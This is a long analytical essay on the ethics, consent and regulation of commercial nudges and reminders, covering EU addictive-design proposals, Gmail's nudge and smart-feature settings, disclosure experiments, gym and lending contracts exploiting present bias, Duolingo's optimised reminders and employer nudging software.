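The proposal would regulate streaks less strictly. Article 17 lists engagement streaks, autoplay and endless scrolling among the features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another recent one, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. But companies would mainly have to let users turn such features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected the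 idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), worries that companies could use the off switch as a defence against a charge of manipulation. In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi had asked for a presumption that addictive design is unfair when it uses emotional profiling. That presumption might have covered the prompt timed to a weak moment if the model inferred the user's mood.

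ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that "addictive design" is a made-up category with no clinical evidence behind it. If features count as addictive because they lead to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, it argues, books and television might count too. The objection to the word "addictive" is fair, but a person can use an app more than they want to without having a disorder. Companies could ask users whether they do, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest.

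The proposal would give tired users less protection. Circumstances would count as making someone vulnerable only if they were "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". An ordinary long day probably wouldn't qualify, so a regulator would have to rely on the general ban on manipulative interfaces. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the text, and if they adopt it, it would not apply until a year after it entered into force.

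In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on an older law against unfair or deceptive practices. Its best-known cases about deceptive design concern money. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million over designs that led players to buy things unintentionally. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult.

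A reminder that falsely says a colleague is waiting could count as deceptive if the claim affects what people do with the product. A truthful streak prompt is much harder to challenge. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh, and the FTC has said since 1980 that emotional impact alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

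## What would meaningful consent to being nudged look like?

A runner who has agreed to play a game with streaks has little reason to complain when the app warns them that a streak is about to end. But people seldom agree to nudges explicitly. They tick a box about data or leave a default setting unchanged, and the company treats that as permission for whatever nudges follow.

The user of an email program could agree to three separate things:

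- the use of their data, so that software can read their messages and work out which ones need a reply
- the receipt of reminders about those messages
- the method of influence, meaning how the program chooses the hour, the wording and the number of reminders

Agreeing to one feature doesn't imply agreeing to the others. An email user may be happy for software to scan their inbox for spam but dislike prompts. Another may want prompts but object to a model that times them for when the user is tired.

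### What Gmail's settings cover

The two switches that came with Gmail's Nudges feature in 2018 control only whether people receive nudges. Digital Trends pointed out that switching them off didn't stop Google's software from scanning the inbox.

In November 2020, Google announced a setting that determined whether it could use data from Gmail, Chat and Meet for "smart" features, such as suggested replies and reminders about bills. Manoharan (2020), a product manager at Google, explained in *New settings for smart features and personalization in Gmail* that people could already turn some individual features on or off, and that the new setting added "a clearer choice over the data processing" behind them. Manoharan gave regulators' emphasis on understandable choices as one reason for the setting, and wanted people to use the features because they valued them, "not because they're simply there".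 Trappe, a marketing blogger who went through the prompt, noticed that neither answer was preselected.

In January 2025 Google began letting people turn features on or off separately for its office programs and its other products, according to The Verge's *Google denies ‘misleading’ reports of Gmail using your emails to train AI*. One setting now covers features within Gmail, Chat and Meet, another covers features across Workspace (the office programs, including Calendar and Drive), and a third covers products such as Maps. All three are off by default for people who live in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or Japan, according to Google's help page. They are on by default for organisations everywhere else, according to its page for administrators. Administrators can change the default, and users can override it.

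It is hard to find out whether these settings still cover nudges. Kyoto University's *What are smart features in Gmail?*, which uses the setting's older name, lists "email nudges" among the features. Google's current examples for the Gmail setting include email sorting, two writing aids and summary cards, but not nudges. The feature still exists. *Gmail Nudges Not Working?* (2026), from Switch Labs, which sells a competing tool, reported in June that both nudge switches were in place and that nudges on phones also required smart features to be on. But Google keeps some features that have their own switches available when smart features are off, and nudges may be among them. Someone who turns smart features off therefore can't be sure that nudges will stop bringing back old messages.

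| Control | Use of data | Receiving reminders | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-feature settings | Yes | Unclear for nudges | No |
| The two switches for nudges | No | Yes | No |
| Snooze button | No | Yes, for one message | The user picks the time |

Only the snooze button gives people any say over how they are nudged. The other controls don't let them cap the number of nudges, rule out late evenings or choose which cues the software may use. Timeful came closer by letting users set how aggressively it filled their free time.

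### What consent means in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear action. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. Google tells users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland that it relies on their consent when they turn on a smart-feature setting, and that they can withdraw it by turning the setting off. Consent would be a poor legal basis for a setting that was on by default.

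Users consent to features that "personalize your experience" in a given group of products. This wording is fairly specific about where their data goes, but gives little detail about how the software may influence them. It covers choosing a message because it matters to the user, but also choosing the hour when they are least able to refuse. So even a user in Paris who reads the notice and deliberately turns the setting on has mainly consented to the use of their data.

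### The dispute over Gmail's defaults

On 19 November 2025 the blogger Dave Jones warned Gmail users that Google had automatically opted them in to AI training on their messages. Malwarebytes, a security company, published a similar report the next day. Google replied on 21 November that it had not changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for many years, and that it did not use Gmail content to train its Gemini model (TechSpot, 2025). A day later Malwarebytes corrected its article, *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power "smart features"* (2025), and blamed the confusion, including its own, on vague new wording and the settings' new position in the menu.

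Google's reply addressed both training and changes to settings. The correction supports Google on training, but there is less certainty about the settings. A member of The Verge's staff found that features they had switched off were on again, though one report could have many explanations. Malwarebytes also wrote that Google described the settings as opt-in. That is true in Europe and Japan, but it conflicts with Google's page for administrators elsewhere. If a security company misread a privacy setting, it is unlikely that most other users understood it.

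In *Thele v. Google*, a lawsuit from the same period, the plaintiffs allege that Google once required people to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, and later turned it on for them by default. According to the National Law Review, Thomas Thele says he never turned the setting on and that nobody told him of the change. According to Google's help page, you agree to the use of your content "when you turn on smart features", but someone whose setting was on from the start never turned them on.

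No court has yet decided whether that matters. In July 2026 Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Gemini had affected their own data, but gave them 21 days to refile (Reuters, *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*, 2026). Wen, a New York litigator, notes a second ground for dismissal, that the plaintiffs could not seek an order against Google because they could remove any future risk by disabling the feature. Bleicher and Landis report in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (2026) that the plaintiffs have since amended their complaint and that the case was still pending on 22 October.

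The judge's point about the off switch is reasonable as a rule about who may sue, but it would be a poor account of consent because it would treat everyone who hasn't got round to turning the feature off as content with it.

### Opt-in, opt-out and inertia

An opt-in system treats silence as refusal. But people who are naive about their present bias keep planning to set up a reminder tomorrow, so opt-in misses many of the people whom reminders could help most.

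An opt-out system reaches present-biased users who would put off turning reminders on, but only because they would also put off turning them off. Leaving the reminders on therefore can't show that they want them. The more present-biased a company thinks its users are, the better its case for turning a feature on for them, but the less it can infer from their leaving it on.

This dilemma is much less serious for stated goals. Someone who presses snooze or asks a calendar to schedule three runs a week has opted in at the moment they wanted help. The difficulty arises mostly with inferred goals, where the user hasn't asked for help. The case for opt-out then depends on how burdensome an unwanted reminder is. An orange label is a small imposition because people can ignore it, but reading their mail to decide where to put the label is a larger one. A company could reasonably require consent to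 read the mail, then turn nudges on by default for those who gave it.

### Making people choose

A company can avoid both defaults by asking everyone at first use and requiring an answer before they continue. If the question sits in a settings menu instead, a naive user can keep putting it off until tomorrow. Requiring an answer prevents this delay, but a "Not now" button allows it again. Many products understandably include one, because people who open their email, for example, want to read it first.

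Without the button, some people will click whatever gets them to their inbox fastest, and a yes given without thought is barely better evidence of consent than a default setting. It might help to ask when the question means something to the user, for instance just after they have found a message they forgot to answer.

A forced choice also can't correct a mistaken belief. People who underestimate how much reminders help them, as the online workers in Bronchetti and colleagues' experiment did, might refuse a feature that would help them. A company should still respect their refusal, which, unlike silence, is a decision. But it could offer a month's trial and ask again at the end, when people know what the reminders are like. The South African women who had already received reminders were keener to have more, so experience can make people more willing as well as less.

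Consent to nudges could also expire after a year unless the user renewed it, so that one click would not lead to a decade of them. People who want nudges but put off renewing would then lose them, so the software would have to force another choice when consent expired. Each extra question takes every user's time, and people who see too many stop reading them. Asking once a year seems about right for an inbox feature, or sooner if the user has ignored the last ten nudges.

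### Agreeing in advance to be held to a plan

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Philosophers call this kind of agreement a Ulysses contract. Some psychiatric patients write one, asking doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse treatment at the time.

In Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme designed by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, workers agreed in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension, and could leave whenever they liked. Like an opt-out system, the scheme relied on inertia to keep people in, but it enrolled only workers who had agreed to join.

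The runner could make a similar agreement in January by telling the app to keep prompting them in March even if they dismiss the prompts. This agreement covers the app's method as well as the goal of running three times a week. It doesn't settle whether the runner's January or March judgement is wiser, but it gives the app permission that it would otherwise have to assume.

The hard part is deciding how the runner can end the agreement. A present-biased runner who can cancel instantly with one tap will do so on the first wet evening, but without any way to cancel, a runner with a bad knee will keep getting unwanted reminders.

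A short delay deals with much of this. If a cancellation takes effect the next day, the runner is deciding only about future runs. The present-biased runner in the earlier example, who only wanted tonight off, valued those at 0.8 each and so has no reason to cancel. The runner who had found running harder than expected and the one who had changed their mind both had a lasting reason to stop. They valued future runs at −0.8, so they would cancel, though they would still get prompts for one more evening. The delay would fail for someone who wants to quit but, being naive about their present bias, keeps putting off the small effort of cancelling.

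Under European law, people may withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. An app that relies on consent would therefore have to let users withdraw it immediately, even if leaving the plan involves a delay. The runner should also be able to limit the kind of pressure they sign up for, because few people in January can picture how a nightly warning about a lost streak would feel when they are injured.

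### Nudging oneself

In *Self-nudging and the citizen choice architect* (2022), the philosopher Samuli Reijula and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig propose that people should learn to nudge themselves. They argue that someone who understands how their surroundings affect them can rearrange those surroundings, for example by moving biscuits out of sight or switching off a phone's notifications. Their examples of self-nudges include reminders. People who design their own nudges know the aim and the method, and can change either.

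Snoozing an email and typing a goal into a calendar are both self-nudging in this sense. Consent is hardly a separate issue when users set up the nudge themselves, so self-nudging is the best answer for people who will do it.

Many users won't set up their own nudges, because naive procrastinators put off the task and don't know their own weaknesses well enough to choose a suitable nudge. Software can help by offering a short menu when someone sets a goal, such as one reminder or three, mornings or evenings, and streaks or no streaks. The menu's designer regains some influence over the user, as Timeful's list of healthy activities showed. Even so, a user who picks "mornings, no streaks" has specified how they want to be nudged in far more detail than Gmail's smart-feature settings allow.

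### Does telling people about a nudge weaken it?

People can't consent to a method they don't know about. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges such as defaults "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, companies that disclose a nudge to get users' consent would typically make it less effective.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning*, using defaults for end-of-life medical care. Their 1,027 participants, all Carnegie Mellon University alumni or New York Times readers, completed a hypothetical advance directive, a document in which people record what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form came with answers already ticked, randomly assigned to favour either comfort or prolonging life.

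When participants didn't know about the defaults, 46.9% of their answers about specific treatments favoured comfort if that was the default, compared with 30.2% if the default was to prolong life. The gap was 17 percentage points for them and 10 for participants who learned about the defaults beforehand. Those participants also learned from the warning that other people had received the opposite defaults, so they had no reason to read the ticked boxes as advice.

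The participants who hadn't known then learned what had happened, including that chance had decided their first form, and filled in the form again with nothing ticked. An 11-point gap remained, with their answers still leaning towards the first form. This is a problem for the argument that people can always change a default later.

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and let them donate any part of it to retire carbon emission permits. Students gave €1.67 on average without a default and €3.24 with a default donation of €8. The average was €2.49 when a message warned students that the default might influence them, €2.92 when it instead explained the default's purpose, and €2.85 when it did both.

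None of the differences between the groups with a default was statistically significant, but each group had only 39 to 46 students. A rough calculation from the spread of donations suggests that the warning could have had any effect from lowering the average donation by €2.00 to raising it by €0.50. The default had added €1.57, so the experiment can't rule out that the warning cancelled that increase completely.

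The later studies are more reassuring overall. Michaelsen's review of the experiments, *Transparency and nudging* (2024), found that disclosure rarely made a nudge less effective. Only one test of a default with real consequences reported a drop, with the share of people donating part of a bonus falling from 62% to 50%. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (2025), a meta-analysis of 117 results from 23 publications, found that people were on average more likely to go along with a nudge when they knew about it.

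Michaelsen gives several reasons not to rely on this too heavily. In several studies, about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple question about what the disclosure said. In one pair of studies, about a third of people noticed that an option was already selected, and only about 60% noticed even when a message pointed it out. Often the nudge steered people toward doing the researcher a favour, such as answering extra questions without pay, and a message about the nudge may have sounded like a request to comply. Defaults account for 88% of the results in the meta-analysis, and leaving a box ticked takes much less effort than writing a careful reply to a former colleague. All but two of the studies in the meta-analysis took place online or in a laboratory.

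It is also unclear whether people consent to a nudge that still works after it is disclosed. They may go along with it because they approve, or because they don't know how to correct for it. Loewenstein and colleagues' second form suggests that the latter is true of at least some people. Asking users what they want before they see the nudge would help to distinguish these reasons.

Michaelsen proposes that people should know that a nudge is present and what it aims at, to guard against manipulation. The reminder timed to a weak moment calls for more disclosure, because the recipient would also need to know how the program chose eleven at night. A company whose model keeps adjusting its methods may be unable to describe them in advance, but it can still promise limits, such as no prompts after nine and no use of data about mood.

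### Can people consent to a surprise?

Announcing a reminder may lead people to rely on it and put off acting, a concern that comes from Ericson's model. With disclosed defaults, the concern is instead that people will resist them. The disclosure experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether announced reminders cause delay, since a ticked box doesn't give anyone a reason to wait.

Consent doesn't require advance notice of every reminder. Michaelsen cites Bovens's distinction between telling people that a type of nudge is in use and making each instance visible. A user could agree to let Gmail bring back some forgotten messages without knowing in advance which ones.

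The email example shows when this would be harmless. The recipient thinks they have a 50% chance of remembering the email tomorrow, so waiting looks worth 1.6 and they reply today, which is worth 2. Now suppose they believe that, if they forget, there is a chance s that the program will bring the message back at some point. Waiting then looks worth

3.2 × (0.5 + 0.5s)

which reaches 2 when s is 0.25. As long as they expect the program to rescue fewer than a quarter of the messages they forget, general consent doesn't change what they do. Keeping the timing secret would not have the same effect. If the recipient were sure that the message would come back eventually, and a late reply were worth just as much, they would wait however long it took.

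If a company tells users that its nudges will miss many messages, they therefore still have a reason to reply now, which they would lose if it advertised a perfect memory. The danger that people will delay because they expect a reminder also seems to be often small in practice, since announcing the reminder in the trial with Mexican firms made it more effective. For now, the case for keeping reminders secret rests on a model with particular assumptions. That is a weak basis for withholding information people need in order to consent.

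### Consent to product tests

Companies learn which reminders work by trying different versions on different users, and Google's legal notice treats this kind of research differently from the features themselves. For users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, Google relies on consent to provide smart features, but it relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, to improve them, develop new ones and carry out research. One of its examples is a user study that helped it develop Smart Reply. If a user turns a setting off, Google stops using their data to improve the feature, but what it has already learned from the data may persist.

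The best-known dispute about such tests involved Facebook. In January 2012 its researchers changed how many emotional posts 689,003 users saw, to find out whether the users' own posts would become more positive or negative. The effects were tiny, but the reaction was large when a scientific journal published the results in 2014. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and the journal published an expression of concern about this.

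One reply is that people object to the wrong thing, since it would be odd to demand consent for testing a nudge but not for launching it. In experiments published in 2019, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that people often disapproved of a randomised comparison between two policies even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone. When Gmail launched Nudges, withholding the feature from a random tenth of users would have exposed fewer people to it and shown whether it did any good.

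That argument works when each version would be acceptable by itself. It doesn't justify testing whether guilt, fear or late hours produce the most replies, because some of those versions would be objectionable even without a test. Such a test would also show a company when users are vulnerable. Because the problem is the method, a company's promise about its methods should cover experiments as well as finished features.

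Asking for explicit consent to every test makes the sample smaller and probably less representative. Only 18% of eligible students volunteered for Patterson's trial of website limits, and people who sign up for a study of reminders are probably not the ones who put everything off. A sensible compromise would be a general notice that the company tests different reminders, a switch that takes people out of all such tests, and specific consent for any version that adds pressure or uses sensitive data. Telling people only afterwards is riskier. In some of the experiments Michaelsen reviewed, participants thought worse of whoever had nudged them if they found out afterwards, but not if they were told in advance.

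## Does it matter that the company profits?

A runner gets the message "Are you going running tonight?" If the runner had simply forgotten, the message does the same good whether it came from a friend, a public health service or a company whose app the runner pays for.

The sender matters more over time. A friend who hears about the runner's bad knee will stop asking. The company's software stops only if someone has designed it to, and the company may lose money when it does. Knowing about the profit motive is therefore little help in evaluating a single message, but it helps predict which messages a company will send, to whom, and for how long.

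### Why a company's nudges might be worse

In *Market nudges and autonomy*, Ivanković and Engelen (2022) argue that anyone who worries about government nudges should worry more about commercial ones. Liberal democracies expect official nudges to be easy to avoid, to serve people's interests as those people see them, and to be publicly defensible. Governments sometimes fail to meet these standards, but voters and the press can then hold them to account. Companies may meet the same standards when doing so is profitable, but few people expect them to do so on principle. Google, for instance, could withdraw Calendar's Goals feature without defending the decision to anyone, whereas a health service that stopped texting its patients might have to explain itself to politicians.

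Ivanković and Engelen also worry about "nudge stacking". Competing companies all have a reason to nudge, so people face many nudges at once, and resisting them takes attention even if each one is mild. Someone with ten apps may get one polite reminder a day from each, and no company has much reason to consider the other nine. They admit that the evidence on cumulative effects is limited, and that some nudges may cancel out and people may learn to ignore others.

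A company's interests can also affect which goals it suggests. A running app could propose "run three times a week" or "plan your week in the app every Sunday". The second may help some people, but it increases use of the app even when it doesn't help.

Over time, a product may change what people want. Ivanković and Engelen borrow a test from the philosopher John Christman, by which a person acts autonomously on a preference if they wouldn't have resisted its development had they paid attention to it, and nothing stopped them from reflecting on it. Someone who took up Spanish for a holiday might, a year later, be practising at midnight to protect a streak. If they would be dismayed to see how that came about, they fail the test. Ivanković and Engelen doubt that a single nudge could change anyone's deepest values, but think a long series in one direction might.

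### Why it might not matter

Often the company and the customer want the same thing. In *Private-Sector Nudging*, Beggs (2016) calls nudges that raise profits and also serve the customer "Pareto nudges", as opposed to those that exploit a bias at the customer's expense. *The Rise of “Nudge” and the Use of Behavioral Economics*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, points out that companies have an incentive to offer helpful nudges to people with biases.

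Ivanković and Engelen do not object to companies selling nudges to people who want them, which they call "selling-a-nudge". Their examples include activity trackers, which people buy because they want a push to exercise. Someone who pays for a planning app because it will keep reminding them is also buying a nudge they want.

Beggs thinks the market should get a chance to nudge helpfully before the government steps in as "nudger of last resort". One exception is when a nudge can't or shouldn't be limited to self-aware or paying customers. That exception covers many people with present bias, because naive procrastinators won't buy help. A feature that is on by default reaches them, but they haven't bought it, so the company can't defend it as something an informed customer asked for.

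Mark White, who wrote *The Manipulation of Choice* (2013), defends companies on different grounds. He argues that governments that nudge presume to know what is good for people, while businesses just want to sell things, and everyone knows to be on guard against them. Ivanković and Engelen reply that indifference to people's aims can be disrespectful too, and that being suspicious of companies in general doesn't show people which techniques are being used on them.

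White's defence applies particularly poorly to reminder products, because a company that promises to know what is important to its users, as Google does, is being presumptuous too. It has the same difficulty finding out what people want that White sees in government, and it also has a financial stake in the answer.

A better argument in the company's defence is that users can leave. A runner who dislikes an app can delete it, and Sugden argues more generally that businesses make money only by offering things people are willing to buy. Some companies consider the risk of losing users when they design notifications. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues describe a system at Twitter that learned when to send push notifications, partly because people who get too many may turn them off. The system improved user retention in a live experiment.

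That kind of discipline protects people only from messages bad enough to make them leave or turn the messages off, and present-biased people put off doing either. Ivanković and Engelen add that customers may not notice a nudge, may think themselves immune, or may talk themselves into liking what they bought. Thaler, who wants all nudges to be transparent, easy to opt out of and likely to help the person nudged, has written that competition can easily encourage exploitation rather than stifle it.

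### Customers who overestimate themselves

Gyms show how much a business can earn from people's mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract at more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $10 a visit. Over their membership they paid $1,400 on average, about $600 more than they would have paid with passes.

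The contract would have made sense if members had gone 9.5 times a month, as users predicted, but they went only 4.17 times. At $80 a month, 9.5 visits would have cost $8.42 each, less than with the pass. At 4.17 visits, each cost about $19, and the club received $80 for visits that would have brought in less than $42 at the pass rate.

Members were also slow to leave. An average of 2.31 full months passed between the last visit and the end of the membership, which at $80 a month comes to about $185. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, while the annual one expired. People on the monthly contract paid more for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year.

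DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that people are overconfident, either about their self-control or about how efficiently they will manage their time. Forgetting could account for the late cancellations but not for the inflated predictions. Someone aware of their own self-control problems might choose a flat fee to make each extra visit free, but they wouldn't overestimate how often they would go. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings, but not the predictions.

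The clubs did send annual members one reminder, a card that came a month before their contract expired and encouraged them to renew. A card telling absent monthly members that they were still paying would have been at least as useful to them, but each one who then cancelled would have cost the club $70 or more a month.

The type of contract also affects how much a gym gains from getting people to exercise. Among annual members, average attendance was 27% higher in the second year, apparently because those who seldom came didn't renew. A gym whose members must choose to renew therefore has a reason to get them to come. That reason is weaker with automatic renewal, because a member who never comes keeps paying until they get round to cancelling. The same is true of a planning app with a monthly subscription.

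### Why competition may not help

A rival offering fairer terms may fail to win these customers, as Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) show with a model of the credit market in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*. In the model, lenders compete for borrowers who are present-biased and underestimate their bias. The resulting contracts offer cheap credit to borrowers who repay quickly and impose large penalties on those who fall behind.

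A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that a lender needs $100 back to break even. It lets the borrower repay either $80.50 after one month, or nothing then and $100 a month later. The borrower's β is 0.8, but they believe it is 0.81:

- when they sign, they expect to compare 80.50 with 0.81 × 100 = 81, and so to repay early
- when the first payment is due, they compare 80.50 with 0.8 × 100 = 80, and wait

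The borrower pays $100 for a loan they thought would cost $80.50. A lender who openly asked for $100 would look $19.50 more expensive and lose the customer. Neither lender makes a profit, because competition has turned the income from late payment into a lower advertised price. The borrower is worse off because they borrow more than they would if they knew the true cost. In the full model, they also repay on a schedule they would have rejected in advance.

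The borrower in this example misjudges their β by only 0.01, so even people who know themselves fairly well can lose a lot. Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that banning large penalties for small delays can make borrowers better off overall, even though it reduces lending.

Free trials that turn into paid subscriptions are similar, since they cost nothing if the user cancels in time. A company that ended every trial automatically would lose the income from people who meant to cancel but didn't, and might have to charge everyone else more. The model is about loans, though, and how well it applies to software depends on how many users wrongly expect to cancel.

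### What the reminder is tuned to

Even a well-meaning company has to choose what its software should try to increase. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, chose completed lessons as the goal for its daily practice reminders. Duolingo's *Hi, it’s Duo* reports that the company used to pick each reminder at random from a pool of messages written by its staff. Its engineers then built a bandit algorithm, which tries different messages, records how often each one leads to a completed lesson, and gradually favours the best.

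The engineers started with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Counting the lessons that followed each message would have been misleading, because some messages go only to people with long streaks, many of whom would practise anyway. So the engineers compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner. They also found that people respond better to messages they haven't seen before, so the algorithm avoids repeating a message too soon. In a live test, more learners completed lessons, and they did so more often. Tens of thousands of new learners also came back.

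A completed lesson is a much better target than an opened app. Suppose Duolingo sent each of three messages to 1,000 similar learners and asked them a week later whether they were glad they had done the lesson.

| Message | Opened the app | Finished a lesson | Glad of it a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A friend has overtaken you" | 160 | 70 | 50 |
| "Your streak ends tonight" | 130 | 100 | 60 |
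| "Time for Spanish" | 100 | 85 | 75 |

An algorithm tuned to opens would choose the first message, one tuned to lessons the second, and one tuned to learners' own later judgement the third. The choice would change even if everyone at the company still wanted the same things for people. Learners' later judgement isn't a perfect standard either, because people may come to approve of whatever they ended up doing.

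Duolingo's measure leaves out two things that matter to users. It ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether someone would have done as well with no message. It also doesn't penalise a message that makes people feel bad without getting them to practise. Duolingo jokes in its article that readers have probably swiped a reminder away and "felt a bit guilty".

Users can also finish lessons without learning the language. In *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, Settles acknowledges that easy material might keep people engaged while challenging them less, and describes a system that adjusts the difficulty to avoid this. *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022) used posts on Duolingo's forums to study what users think about the misuse of its game-like features. Forum posts are good evidence of what bothers users, but they are a poor way to estimate how many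 users share a complaint.

*Memdora* (2026) warns that rewarding users merely for turning up may produce superficial engagement, so its flashcard app instead rewards five continuous minutes of study or 100 reviewed cards a day. That is closer to what learners want, though someone in a hurry could still flick through 100 cards without learning any.

Companies have obvious reasons to want users to return. In *How Duolingo reignited user growth*, Mazal says that leaderboards, push notifications, improvements to the streak and other efforts helped raise the number of daily users 4.5-fold over four years, and that this growth propelled Duolingo towards its stock-market flotation in 2021. Many of those users presumably wanted to practise every day. But someone who returns only out of worry about a streak adds just as much to the number of daily users, and someone who happily stops after learning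 enough Spanish for a holiday reduces it.

For email, the equivalent choice is between getting people to open the inbox and getting them to deal with messages they care about. People send some replies unwillingly, so a measure that served the recipient would also have to count the times they told the program to drop a message and it did.

### When the employer pays

Some people get nudges that somebody else has bought for them. Humu, co-founded by Google's former head of human resources, Laszlo Bock, sold employers a system for nudging their staff. Bersin's *Perceptyx Acquires Humu* (2023) reports that it had raised over $100 million before the survey company Perceptyx bought it. HR Brew's *Technically HR* (2023) reports that Humu had nearly 2,000 nudges, linked to about 96 behaviours, and delivered them by email, Slack or Teams.

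HCM Technology Report's *Perceptyx Acquires Humu to Strengthen Employee Listening* gives two examples. If surveys showed that a few people dominated meetings, the system could advise quieter employees to speak up. It could also prompt managers to introduce new workers to others.

Ivanković and Engelen leave employees out of their argument, and "selling-a-nudge" doesn't describe software bought by an employer well, because the informed customer is the employer and the person nudged is the employee. Competition doesn't help the employee much, since sellers compete for the employer's money. An employee may also have to change jobs to get away from the software, whereas a running app can be deleted in a few seconds.

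The employer's aims will often suit the staff too. Perceptyx said the purchase would improve "both the employee experience and business results". The World Economic Forum's profile *Humu Inc* lists productivity and retention among the things the company's nudges improve. Retention is good for the employer, but not always for an employee with a better offer elsewhere. A product designed to serve employees would sometimes suggest asking for a pay rise or turning down a project.

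Employers may openly ask for much of this behaviour. Introducing new colleagues is part of a manager's job, so the request is fair whether or not the manager shares the goal. The request is harder to defend if the message presents the employer's goal as the employee's own. According to the same profile, Humu's nudges gradually adapt to the timing, messages and "motivational techniques" that get each employee to act. Unlike most friends who might know which appeals work on someone, an employer also sets that person's salary.

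Employees could refuse freely only if they had an unsubscribe link and knew that their manager couldn't see who had used it or which nudges they had ignored. If a trial found higher productivity, the employer could judge whether the product was worth buying. But to find out whether it served the staff, researchers would have to ask them in confidence, including those who had since left.

### Checks for a product team

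Lades and Delaney (2020), in *Nudge FORGOOD*, organize the ethical debate about nudging under seven headings for policymakers: fairness, openness, respect, goals, opinions, options and delegation. Each heading has a question, such as whether people accept the policy's means and ends, or whether a better policy exists.

A team could apply Lades and Delaney's headings to a running app's warning that a streak will end at midnight. The warning does well on openness, because anyone can see what it is for, and it promotes a good goal, regular exercise. It does worse on fairness, because it is hardest on people who are ill or injured, and on options, because the app could suggest a shorter run instead. Lades and Delaney deliberately do not say how to trade the headings off against each other, so the team would still have to decide whether the warning's faults outweigh its merits.

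Delegation poses a particular problem for companies. It concerns whether policymakers have the right and the ability to use the power that others have delegated to them, and nobody elects an app's designers. *Businesses FORGOOD*, Gillard and Ho's version for companies, asks instead whether the company has the "regulatory right and ability" to go ahead. That is close to asking whether the nudge is legal, although the paper also encourages more ambitious companies to ask whether it is ethical.

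Their basic question about goals is also easy to pass. The question is whether a nudge is meant to improve outcomes for the people it targets, its beneficiaries "and/or" other stakeholders. Those stakeholders could include shareholders, so a nudge that only raised profits might qualify. Gillard and Ho's "gold standard" prevents this by requiring clear benefits for the people targeted. Under that standard, companies should also disclose conflicts of interest, make opting out easy and consider a review by people who didn't design the nudge. A company that wants to use the framework for reminders should start with the gold standard.

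The framework is voluntary, and Gillard and Ho leave adoption and oversight for later. They hope that customer loyalty will cover the cost of ethical design, but the gym members kept their memberships for months after they had stopped going. LSE's *Wider World Behavioural Science Ethics Initiative* is seeking 10 to 12 organisations to help develop tools for companies.

Checklists like these work best for a single planned nudge. Duolingo's staff write their messages in advance, so they could review each one, but an algorithm decides which ones a learner sees over a year. A team should therefore also review the measure the algorithm optimizes, and describe a user for whom a higher score would be bad, such as the injured runner. When the team compares reminders with no reminders, it could ask people in both groups after a month whether they are doing what they wanted to do.

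It should also look for useful reminders that the company doesn't send because they would cost it money. A planning app could tell subscribers that their free trial ends tomorrow, or that they haven't opened the app for two months and are still paying. It could even stop charging them until they come back.
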